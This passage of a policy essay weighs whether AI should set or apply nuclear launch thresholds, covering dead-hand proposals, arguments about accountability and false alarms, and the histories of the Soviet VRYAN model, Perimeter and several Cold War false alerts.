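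A better argument concerns leaders who fear that an attack would kill them before they could respond. That fear gives them a reason to launch early. If a machine guaranteed retaliation, they could wait, and an enemy would gain less by killing them. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that Perimeter served this purpose by letting Soviet leaders ride out a first strike. In the threshold formula, guaranteed retaliation reduces the extra loss from waiting, which moves the threshold closer to certainty.

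This argument supports a different machine from the one they propose. To allow leaders to wait, a machine must not launch until warheads have exploded and contact with the leadership has failed. Their automatic mode responds to incoming weapons, so it would launch on warning. A false alarm could still trigger a launch, with no person involved who might have waited.

Other measures could guarantee retaliation. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup infrastructure, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, and letters of last resort, which tell submarine commanders what to do if their government is destroyed. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says in ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI* that the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders. He thinks Russia had more reason to automate because it trusted its own people less.

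Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, predicts more generally that the more confident a state is that its weapons would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted. The argument from assured retaliation is therefore weakest for the United States, the country for which Lowther and McGiffin made it. That could change if AI helped rivals find its submarines. McGuire says the United States cannot count on keeping them hidden over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official interviewed alongside McGuire, does not think the danger is close.

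Supporters also point out that machines do not panic or get tired. A president woken at night may do both. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in their staff's regular nuclear command exercises. Lowther adds that critics expect AI to be perfect even though people make mistakes because of stress, groupthink and bias.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, replies that fear is useful here, since people who feel no horror at nuclear war are probably the wrong people to decide on one. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes three Cold War crises in which individuals showed more restraint than the doctrine of the day called for, and argues that a system trained on that doctrine might have recommended an attack. Three crises that ended well are a small and favourable sample, and Brookings concedes that a very good AI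 might also have shown restraint. Lowther and McGiffin also recommend that presidents rehearse, which a government worried about panic could arrange without giving the threshold to a machine.

The most interesting argument for delegation is that people could inspect the threshold. Nobody can examine the threshold in a president's head, and the president may not know what it is. Advisers could read a written threshold, test it against hypothetical attacks and correct it before a crisis. Lowther and McGiffin's peacetime conference would produce something similar, although they present it as a way to improve the president's decisions.

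But a threshold can be written down without a machine to apply it. A president could tell officers never to recommend launching on warning of fewer than a certain number of missiles, and auditors could inspect that instruction. Software might make the threshold harder to inspect. As Lin explains, a machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot translate into rules they understand. "Respond if more than 100 missiles are coming" is clear, but the way the software counts missiles may not be. It is also unclear what makes one of the president's chosen scenarios the "closest" to a real attack that matches none of them.

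Inspection also has to be secret, because an enemy who learned the threshold could attack just below it or fake the evidence needed to cross it. The inspection argument works well for written thresholds and for software that follows readable rules, but it gives little support to a threshold that a system has learned from data.

### The case against delegation

A person who misreads an alarm usually takes some minutes over it, giving colleagues a chance to notice, while software can pass an error through several systems before anyone looks. If some errors are inevitable and nobody can undo a launch, a machine should not be able to launch before people have time to catch its mistakes. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, gives a version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He worries less about an automated launch, which governments can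 easily forbid, than about small errors that spread between connected systems and give leaders false confidence.

In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) identified about 99 American NC3 systems from public sources and judged that some 39 per cent could plausibly use deep learning, the form of machine learning behind most recent AI. The same percentage of 240, the highest estimate of the number of systems, is about 93. If each of the 93 gave a correct output 999 times in 1,000, and their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Many of those errors would have nothing to do with a launch, but small error rates add up quickly when one system feeds another.

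Lowther and McGiffin respond by requiring all the algorithms to agree, which they compare to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes do not line up. This works only if the algorithms make different mistakes, and algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks may well share some. In 1979, someone loaded a training tape by mistake, and Lin thinks an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack. Several such algorithms would probably have agreed that the attack was real.

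Requiring agreement also makes the system miss more attacks. If three algorithms each recognise 99 per cent of real attacks, and their errors are independent, all three agree in only 97 per cent. In the other 3 per cent the system refers the decision to a person, but the attacks that are supposed to justify a dead hand are those in which that person may already have been killed.

Another objection is that a learning system needs examples, and nobody has an example of a nuclear missile attack. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated data, and Lin adds that people can recognise a bad output only if they can compare it with the truth. Lowther and McGiffin accept part of this objection, writing in their 2019 article that nuclear conflict offers a program no chance to learn by repetition, unlike the board game Go.

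Human officers have never seen a nuclear attack either, so the lack of examples does not rule out every use of AI. It is a much stronger objection to letting AI set the decision threshold than to letting it filter sensor data. Sensors already collect plenty of data, which Lowther and McGiffin say could train algorithms for specific tasks such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. Such tasks mostly concern the detection threshold. The decision threshold depends on whether the launch is an attack and what the enemy intends, and Lin considers AI poorly suited to judging intent because there is no clear answer to check its judgements against.

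An adversary might also feed the machine false evidence. O'Brien expects rivals to flood American sensors with misleading data before a crisis and to attack sensors and communication links once fighting starts, leaving the system to interpret missing data as well as false data. A Go program, by contrast, always has the exact position of every piece. Singer says that making systems resistant to manipulated inputs has proved very difficult.

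People fall for deceptions too, and McGuire notes that AI can help to expose fakes. But someone who stole a copy of a machine with a fixed threshold could try thousands of false attacks on it in private until one worked, which nobody can do with a president. The deceiver would not have to be the apparent attacker. Horowitz mentions interference by third parties, who might have their own reasons to set two nuclear states against each other.

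The accountability argument is simpler. Only someone who can be held accountable for the result should decide whether to kill millions of people. A machine cannot be held accountable, so it should not make that decision. O'Brien quotes a 1970s IBM training document that draws the same conclusion about management decisions.

Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the president is accountable because the president chose the responses and switched the system to automatic. That is a fair answer for those choices, but not for the confidence level, which the president never chose. If the system launched on a false alarm because it treated 97 per cent confidence as enough, the president and the engineer could truthfully deny, respectively, having approved that figure and having ordered a launch.

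After a nuclear war, there might be no court or electorate left to hold anyone to account. Accountability would therefore help mainly before a war, by giving a particular person a reason to worry about the decision.

Automation also removes people who could refuse. In the ChinaTalk interview, the host Jordan Schneider finds some comfort in the number of people a launch order has to pass through, down to the two officers in the missile silo. But McGuire says that the United States trains its crews to obey a valid order and is confident that they would. Horowitz suggests that autocrats might welcome automation because it removes soldiers who could disobey.

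People disagree partly because they have different kinds of refusal in mind. Refusing a valid order weakens deterrence, but disbelieving a doubtful alarm is part of a warning officer's job. Critics of delegation can defend the power to disbelieve an alarm without defending disobedience. A machine that sets the threshold would remove that power even if every missile crew stayed in place.

Finally, rivals might copy the system. Lowther sees competition as a reason to act, because Russia and China have no moral qualms about AI and may force the United States to adopt technologies that its leaders now reject. Shanahan, by contrast, warns that the mere belief that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. Ellsberg's critical risk helps explain why. A country that thinks its rival's machine might launch by mistake has more reason to fear being struck first, and therefore to strike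 early itself.

Lowther and McGiffin reply that an announced automatic response would make the adversary more cautious, and researchers have tested this claim with surveys. There is little history of countries copying such systems. McGuire says that even Russia does not think in terms of a "dead hand gap", and the United States did not match Perimeter. But the United States had submarines that could survive a first strike, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a more vulnerable country would do.

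### Whether any government would delegate a launch

Singer thinks political leaders will not give the threshold to a machine, because they have too much confidence in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. Elected leaders would also face a public outcry, and authoritarian ones are even less willing to share power. China's rules give launch authority to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Militaries want AI for finding and hitting moving targets quickly, while most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

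Shanahan also wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making. The procurement study is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government is unlikely to publicize its most secret nuclear project. Horowitz's point about disobedient soldiers also weakens Singer's argument, because an autocrat who wants to keep all the power might prefer a machine that carries out their wishes to a general who might not.

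Lin goes further and says that "no serious proposal has emerged" to let a computer make the actual decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode looks very much like such a proposal, unless a president who chose the responses years earlier counts as having made the decision. Governments could promise never to delegate a launch and still disagree about whether such a system broke the promise.

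Singer also claims that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. This is less reassuring, because a leader with ten minutes and no other information may not have formed a judgement of their own. A threshold can also move into the warning software without any leader having to give up power, and setting it there might look like an ordinary engineering decision.

The practical argument is therefore mostly about whether AI should advise commanders. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, rejects giving AI authority over military action but wants it to estimate how adversaries would react. In a hypothetical example, American forces destroy a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. A model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks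 on American bases, a 20 per cent chance that China does nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

Such a model would estimate China's doctrinal threshold without settling whether a 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation was acceptable. That separation is a strength of Peters's proposal. Its weakness is that nobody could tell whether the right figure was 12 per cent or 3, because there are no past cases to compare it with. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI is useful for mapping many possible paths through a crisis rather than for predicting which one will happen. A list of paths that planners had overlooked would be useful even if nobody could attach reliable percentages to them.

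### When AI sets the threshold and a person acts on it

A possible compromise is to let software set the threshold while the president still gives the order. Lin imagines a chain that runs from satellites and radars to a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader, with no people in between. This technically meets the requirement for a human in the loop, but the leader knows nothing about the attack except what the system has reported.

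Letting a machine set the threshold differs from letting it launch, because a false signal starts a war only if the president acts on it. How much this matters depends on how often the president would reject false signals. A president who rejected half of them would prevent half of the accidental wars, but one who rejected only one in a hundred would prevent almost none. The consequences would then be nearly the same as those of an automatic launch. The main difference would be that the president was blamed for a judgement they could not check.

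To refuse for good reasons, the president needs some evidence that did not come through the software. In Marsh's six false alarms, staff at the sensor sites supplied it. If software replaced those staff, there would be nobody to call. The president also needs to know what the signal means, or the value judgement behind it can go unnoticed.

Philosophers of science debated a similar problem in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work, whether or not they notice.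 By the same reasoning, software that displays "attack confirmed" has a judgement built into it about how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed attack.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine. The evidence that it contains no live virus might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and people can't tell from the hypothesis alone which use is intended.

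Jeffrey's point applies well to missile warning, because an alarm leads to several decisions. A 5 per cent chance of attack may be enough to justify moving the president to safety, since a false alarm would do little harm, but it would be far too low to justify a launch. People can use a different threshold for each action if the system reports the probability, but not if it reports only "attack" or "no attack", because it has then already applied one threshold to all of them.

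Suppose a president thinks that launching on a false alarm would be 999 times as bad as the extra loss from waiting during a real attack. That president's threshold for launching is a 99.9 per cent probability that an attack is real. The software's engineers assumed a ratio of 99, so it signals at 99 per cent. If the software estimates the probability at 99.5 per cent, a president who sees that figure will wait, but one who sees only "launch threshold reached" may give an order that contradicts their own values.

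Rudner's answer to Jeffrey was that reporting a probability of 99.5 per cent also means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports that figure. Someone has to decide which signals to discard as noise and when the analysis is good enough to report. Those decisions also involve values, so reporting a probability does not remove every hidden judgement. But it does return the largest one, how to weigh a mistaken war against a weaker retaliation, to the person with the authority to make it.

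Setting the threshold in software sometimes just moves the same choice earlier, which is not always bad. Letters of last resort also settle a terrible question in advance, and a president may well think more clearly with a free afternoon than with seven minutes. If a president picks 99.9 per cent after hearing the arguments and software merely applies the figure, the president has made the moral choice, and the arrangement is close to a standing order. If an engineer fixes the figure by adjusting how training penalises each kind of error, someone without authority has made the choice. If the software infers the figure from old exercises and doctrine, nobody has made it. Both of those cases are morally much closer to delegating the launch, even though a human still gives the order.

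A fixed threshold that a president chose in peacetime can still become wrong, because the loss from waiting changes. It rises if the enemy has begun sinking missile submarines, and falls once the president is safely in the air. Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode also shows the president the response closest to their own earlier choice. A president may find it harder to overrule their own past decision than a general's advice, especially if they have forgotten what they assumed when they made it.

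### If AI became better than human officers

Schneider notes in the ChinaTalk interview that Waymo's self-driving cars already drive better than people, and asks why we should prefer a sleep-deprived 25-year-old to a better machine for intelligence and targeting. On strategy, Peters similarly writes that if AI can predict an adversary's response better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use" it.

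This seems right for detection. If software could tell missiles from sunlight more reliably than officers could, keeping it out of the warning system would cause avoidable false alarms and missed attacks. Horowitz uses "trust gap" to mean reluctance to use a technology that has become reliable, and compares it with Union generals' preference for muzzle-loading rifles in the American Civil War after better ones were available. But Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust might still be useful in missile warning, as a guard against automation bias.

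Someone would still have to judge how much worse a mistaken war is than a late retaliation, and being good at recognising missiles does not qualify a machine to make that judgement.

Human officers could also remain useful after the software became more accurate than they are. Suppose that 9,999 out of every 10,000 launch signals were correct, and that a mistaken launch was 999 times as bad as the extra loss from waiting. An officer who stopped half of the mistaken launches would be worth keeping as long as they blocked fewer than about 5 per cent of the justified ones, even though they would be far less accurate overall than the machine. The officer would need a different source of information, because the machine's output alone would give them little basis for telling correct signals from mistaken ones.

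The same arithmetic also limits the case for a human veto. If only one signal in a million were wrong, an officer who stopped half of the mistaken launches could block no more than about one justified launch in 2,000 before doing more harm than good. If the machine were accurate enough, a human veto could therefore increase the expected loss, and an argument for human control based only on human accuracy would fail. But someone would first have to demonstrate such a low error rate without ever having observed a nuclear attack.

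Some defenders of human control argue instead about who should have the authority to launch. Shanahan says that AI will come to match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks, but that launching nuclear weapons must remain a human responsibility. Vaddi calls nuclear use "inherently a political decision", which has to take in the president's experience and feelings as well as the analysis. If accuracy were all that mattered, Vaddi says, governments could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago, without AI.

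## The historical record: VRYAN, Perimeter and false alarms

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began running a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model compared Soviet and American power, and the KGB hoped it would show when the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt the United States into striking first. VRYAN is the closest known case to software setting a nuclear launch threshold, although historians dispute how much attention Soviet leaders paid to it.

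### What VRYAN calculated

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) gives the fullest public description of VRYAN. It is a top-secret review that the US government released in 2015 with many deletions. According to the Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer model. Military and economic specialists built one with 40,000 weighted elements. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo is said to have received monthly reports based on the model.

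VRYAN gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. They regarded 40 as the critical level, below which the KGB and the military leadership would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45, which is the only reading that has become public.

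According to a partly deleted passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. Taken literally, this would make 40 a threshold for attack in Soviet doctrine, and Soviet weakness itself would provoke the attack. The deletions hide who made this claim, so nobody outside the government can judge how that person knew. The Board found no sign that anyone had tied the model to military plans, or that the Politburo had drawn up contingency plans based on the model's scores. It could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

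VRYAN did not detect missiles, but in a crisis a low score could have made a leader more likely to believe that the next alarm was real.

The model's most serious flaw was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. VRYAN could measure how far behind the Soviet Union was, but not whether being behind made an attack more likely, so better data would not have helped if the assumption was wrong.

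The weights probably added another bias. They reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet officials considered decisive in the Second World War. That war began for the Soviet Union with a surprise German invasion in June 1941, and in 1984 General Akhromeyev, then a deputy defence minister, compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before the invasion. Labour and raw materials mattered greatly in a four-year war but would hardly matter in an hour-long nuclear exchange. A shrinking workforce could therefore have lowered the score without making an American attack any more likely. The individual elements are still secret, so this is an inference from how the KGB chose them.

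A single ratio is also a poor measure of deterrence. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise US attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their wartime objectives required. A Soviet planner might have found that shortfall alarming, but about 1,500 warheads would still have given any American president a strong reason not to attack.

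The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and because it put a number on a confusing situation. But Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, warned that the Soviet Union had a record of computer projects that were never implemented (quoted in Jones, Blanton and Harper, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, 2015). VRYAN would also fail several modern audit tests, if only because nobody had outcomes to compare its scores with.

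### Collectors who knew what to look for

VRYAN shared its name with a worldwide search for signs of an attack, which historians usually call Operation or Project RYaN. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He made the search the agency's top priority and wanted the first instructions ready by November. Some officers abroad thought the instructions were badly designed because they had been rushed.

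The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists the signs that Soviet and allied intelligence officers were meant to watch for. Some would be excellent evidence, such as an order to troops to launch missiles. Many others could occur in any government under pressure:

- a large number of official cars parked at the White House
- former presidents arriving in Washington
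- officials leaving dinners and balls unexpectedly
- government employees working on evenings, Sundays and holidays

The list also includes blood-donation campaigns, the mass slaughter of livestock, transfers of money to Swiss banks and the closure of large museums.

None of these signs is silly individually, since a government that expected nuclear retaliation might well collect blood and store meat. But the list does not give the frequency of any sign in ordinary times, so an analyst could not have calculated a likelihood ratio from it. It also contains no signs that would count against an attack. According to the list, the authorities might close museums under a pretext such as repairs, so an innocent explanation could not reassure an analyst.

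Suppose ten such signs each appear on 90 per cent of days before an attack and on 10 per cent of other days. Each sign multiplies the odds of an attack by nine. An analyst who treated all ten as independent would multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, enough to turn a prior of one in a million into near certainty. But a hostage crisis could bring officials back from holiday, fill the car park and tighten security at once. If the ten signs always appeared together, seeing all of them would multiply the odds by only nine, and an attack would still be extremely unlikely.

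The KGB's reporting rules made matters worse, because an officer could expect trouble for missing a sign of attack but not for reporting a useless one. From February 1983, the KGB's London station had to report every two weeks, even if it had found nothing. In early 1984 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told officers that they must not fail to notice preparations for a nuclear attack.

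The London officers who worked on the subject did not believe an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They still sent whatever they could find. One report described a local campaign for blood donors, and in March 1984 Moscow praised it as especially interesting. The same month, London sent an urgent cable, marked strategically important, about a cruise missile exercise its officers had read about in a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report.

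As was usual in the KGB, field reports did not identify their specific sources, so analysts in Moscow could easily have mistaken a newspaper story for secret intelligence. The Board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' fear led to more reports, which increased the fear. Even a careful analyst at headquarters would have struggled to correct for this, because officers forwarded what matched the list and little else.

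### The 1983 war scare

Historians disagree about whether all this nearly led to war in November 1983. Relations between the superpowers were already very bad. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that those missiles would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. That calculation appears to have relied on the wrong range for the Pershing II. Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 kilometres, but it was actually 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

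From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. According to the Board, Soviet forces took steps that the United States had previously seen only in real crises. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, some at 30 minutes' notice. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet commanders stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

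Jones and colleagues call the Board's review the strongest evidence that the danger was real, because it was the only study written with access to all the American intelligence files on the subject. They also credit Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, who recommended against raising the American alert level in response. The Board thought Perroots had made the right choice but had been lucky, since nobody had told the officers involved how worried Soviet leaders might be.

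The main sceptical account, Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), draws on archives from former Warsaw Pact countries and finds that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during the exercise. Miles traces most of the alarming story to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. The documents Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed but do not connect it to Able Archer. Soviet officials' otherwise candid memoirs do not mention the exercise, and Kryuchkov regarded the airliner incident as the most dangerous episode of the decade.

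Some records from the time also point that way. In July 1981, two months after the speech to the KGB, Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. In a document dated 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer began, East German officials report Kryuchkov as saying that work on detecting a surprise attack was continuing but that there had been no central decisions yet (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Project RYaN*).

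Sources also disagree about the dates. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* notes that, according to Miles, the alert in East Germany and Poland ended before the exercise started. The Board says the alert ended around 11 November, the exercise's last day. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) reproduces a letter that cites a US Air Force report to correct another historian's starting date of 2 November for the exercise. If the exercise started later, as the letter argues, Soviet commanders stopped flights three days before it began. They may have been preparing for the exercise, which the Board says they expected between 3 and 11 November, or reacting to something else.

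The two accounts are easier to reconcile because precautions require much less certainty than a launch. The movement of nuclear weapons is therefore good evidence that some Soviet officers were worried, but it does little to show that anyone was close to ordering a strike.

The evidence that VRYAN influenced events is weaker still. The Board gives detailed figures for the model, but they come from sources that the public cannot check, and they are hard to reconcile with Miles's description of a project in its early stages. Neither the Board nor Miles identifies a decision that anyone made because of a score. The Board attributed the fading of Soviet fears in late 1984 and early 1985 to the fact that the expected attack had not come, the cost of matching the American build-up and the departure of the most suspicious leaders, and did not mention an improvement in the score. VRYAN is much more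 useful as an example of how people can build bias into a threshold than as a case of a machine nearly starting a war.

American analysts also made errors. An official estimate in May 1984 stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, but admitted that information about those leaders' thinking was inadequate. Analysts had also assumed that if they had no information about a Soviet unit's readiness, the unit had not raised it. According to Blair, NORAD was prepared to treat missing data in a crisis as a sign of attack. Either assumption could bias a warning system, whether people or software applied it.

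The Board wanted analysts to set out each major explanation of what they were seeing, with a rough probability and an estimate of the danger if the government wrongly rejected it. This would give political leaders the two estimates they need to apply a threshold.

### Perimeter

Perimeter addressed a different problem, which was that an attack might kill the Soviet leaders before they could respond. According to the Board, probably no more than three Soviet political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, and in a surprise attack they might have had ten minutes to do it. Three general secretaries died in office in less than three years. The Board wrote that if the leaders failed to act, the Soviet arsenal would "probably sit by, helpless".

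David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives one of the most detailed accounts of Perimeter. Hoffman's sources included Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, which entered service in 1985. In this account, a launch depended on three conditions:

1. The political or military leadership had switched the system on in advance, presumably during a crisis.
2. The duty officers had lost contact with the leadership.
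3. Sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, through light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure.

A small team of officers in a deep bunker would check the three conditions. If all of them held, the officers were supposed to launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets crossed the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Machines would detect the explosions and relay the order, but people would activate the system beforehand and launch the command rockets.

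It is less clear how much the officers were free to decide. They had a checklist, permission from leaders who might already be dead, and almost no other information. An officer could refuse to launch, but would have had little basis for concluding that the sensors were wrong. In practice, much of the threshold had been set by whoever decided how many explosions the sensors must detect and how long a silence from Moscow counted as lost contact.

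Perimeter was much less exposed to false alarms than a system that launches on warning, because it waited for explosions. But its conditions were not independent. In a crisis serious enough for leaders to activate it, communications would also be likely to fail. A single accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow might have satisfied two of the conditions, depending on how the designers had set the sensors.

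Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether the system could ever have acted alone. According to Hoffman, Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, but some officials interviewed after the Cold War described a system that would launch automatically once someone had switched it on. The system's present state is even less certain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, and a retired Russian general said in 2018 that it had been improved. Outsiders cannot confirm either statement or find out whether officers still staff the bunker. Russia has a reason to make the system sound formidable, since Perimeter is meant to persuade enemies that killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation.

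Perimeter also shows how little even well-informed outsiders may know. In 1990, about five years after the system entered service, the Board wrote that there was "no evidence" that authority to release nuclear weapons had passed to the Soviet General Staff or to the commanders of the nuclear forces. Unless the deleted passages say otherwise, the Board, despite its access to top-secret intelligence, had missed an arrangement that let a few officers in a bunker start a retaliatory strike.

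### How often the American system raised an alarm

The best public figures on American alarms come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a pair of failures in June 1980. It describes three kinds of conference that officers could call to assess a possible attack. A missile display conference connected the duty officers at the main command posts. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

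| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore met about twice a week to consider whether something might threaten North America, and only about one meeting in 37 led to a threat assessment. As of October 1980, they had never called a missile attack conference.

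The four threat assessments had different causes. In October 1979 a radar picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the path of one looked unusual. In November 1979 and June 1980 there was no object, and the false reports came from NORAD's own computers and communications equipment. Better sensors would not have prevented those two, which became the best-known American false alarms.

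### November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass missile attack on the United States. Someone had let simulated attack data into the live warning system. The simulated attack was realistic, so officers could not dismiss it as implausible. They checked with the satellite and radar sites, where staff had seen no missiles.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2.26 in the morning, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because bombers would have only minutes to escape a real attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command centre also began to receive reports of submarine-launched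 missiles.

Officers at all the command posts soon decided that the reports were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the displays did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to each command post as well as through NORAD. If they had received only NORAD's processed version, they would have lacked their best evidence.

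The cause was a faulty computer chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD staff could not see the false messages because they had no display of what they were sending.

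People then made the incident worse. A duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically set off precautions, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming. Three days later, NORAD staff ran the live system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again.

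The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to war and that the "human part" of the system had worked. They were less confident that officers busy looking for a fault would have recognised a real attack if one had followed the false data.

Several of the repairs relied on more software. NORAD added programs to check that each message matched the data it was supposed to contain, and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. A computer could make that comparison too. Receiving the sensor data by a separate route probably protected the United States more than any special human talent for spotting errors did.

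### September 1983 and January 1995

Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983, had much less information when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov later said the computer had given the warning its highest reliability rating. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov doubted the warning because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The system was also new. According to the Board, Soviet satellites achieved full coverage of the American missile fields only in 1983. Radar operators reported no missiles, but at first this was weak evidence of a false alarm. A land-based American missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and Soviet radars could detect it only for about the last 13. Even in a real attack, they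 might have detected nothing for the first 17 minutes or so.

Accounts differ about what Petrov did next. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* reports that he breached protocol by not telling his superiors, which averted "a panicked retaliation". In interviews, Petrov said he telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. In either case, he had no authority to launch, and nobody can know how the leadership would have responded to a different report.

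Petrov later said that the odds had seemed about even. If so, his report of a "false alarm" was far more definite than his belief. He in effect applied a threshold on behalf of everyone further up the chain, as software does when it displays only "attack" or "no attack". The result was good, but the leaders had no more say in that threshold than if an engineer had programmed it.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 is the only one of the four known to have reached a head of state. Russian radar operators detected a large rocket rising from the coast of Norway, and its early flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. Scientists had launched the research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

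President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to military commanders, for the first time. Officers followed the rocket for several minutes and saw that it was heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that the episode was as serious as Yeltsin suggested. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, so the error was in how people passed on information and how officers interpreted what they saw. A warning system with access to the Norwegian notice could have classified the launch correctly from the start, with or without AI.

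### What this record leaves out

People recognised all four alarms as false, which is the usual argument for keeping people in charge. But because the cases include no real attack, an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would also have been right every time. The cases therefore cannot show how often a careful officer would dismiss a real attack, and a threshold has to avoid missing real attacks as well as acting on false alarms.

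Survivorship bias makes the record look even better. A full nuclear war might have left few historians or archives, so people studying false alarms would probably find themselves in a world where none had caused such a war, even if the danger had been high. Four cases are also too few to show much about the risk. If each alarm had carried a 10 per cent chance of a launch, there would still have been about a two in three chance that all four ended without one.

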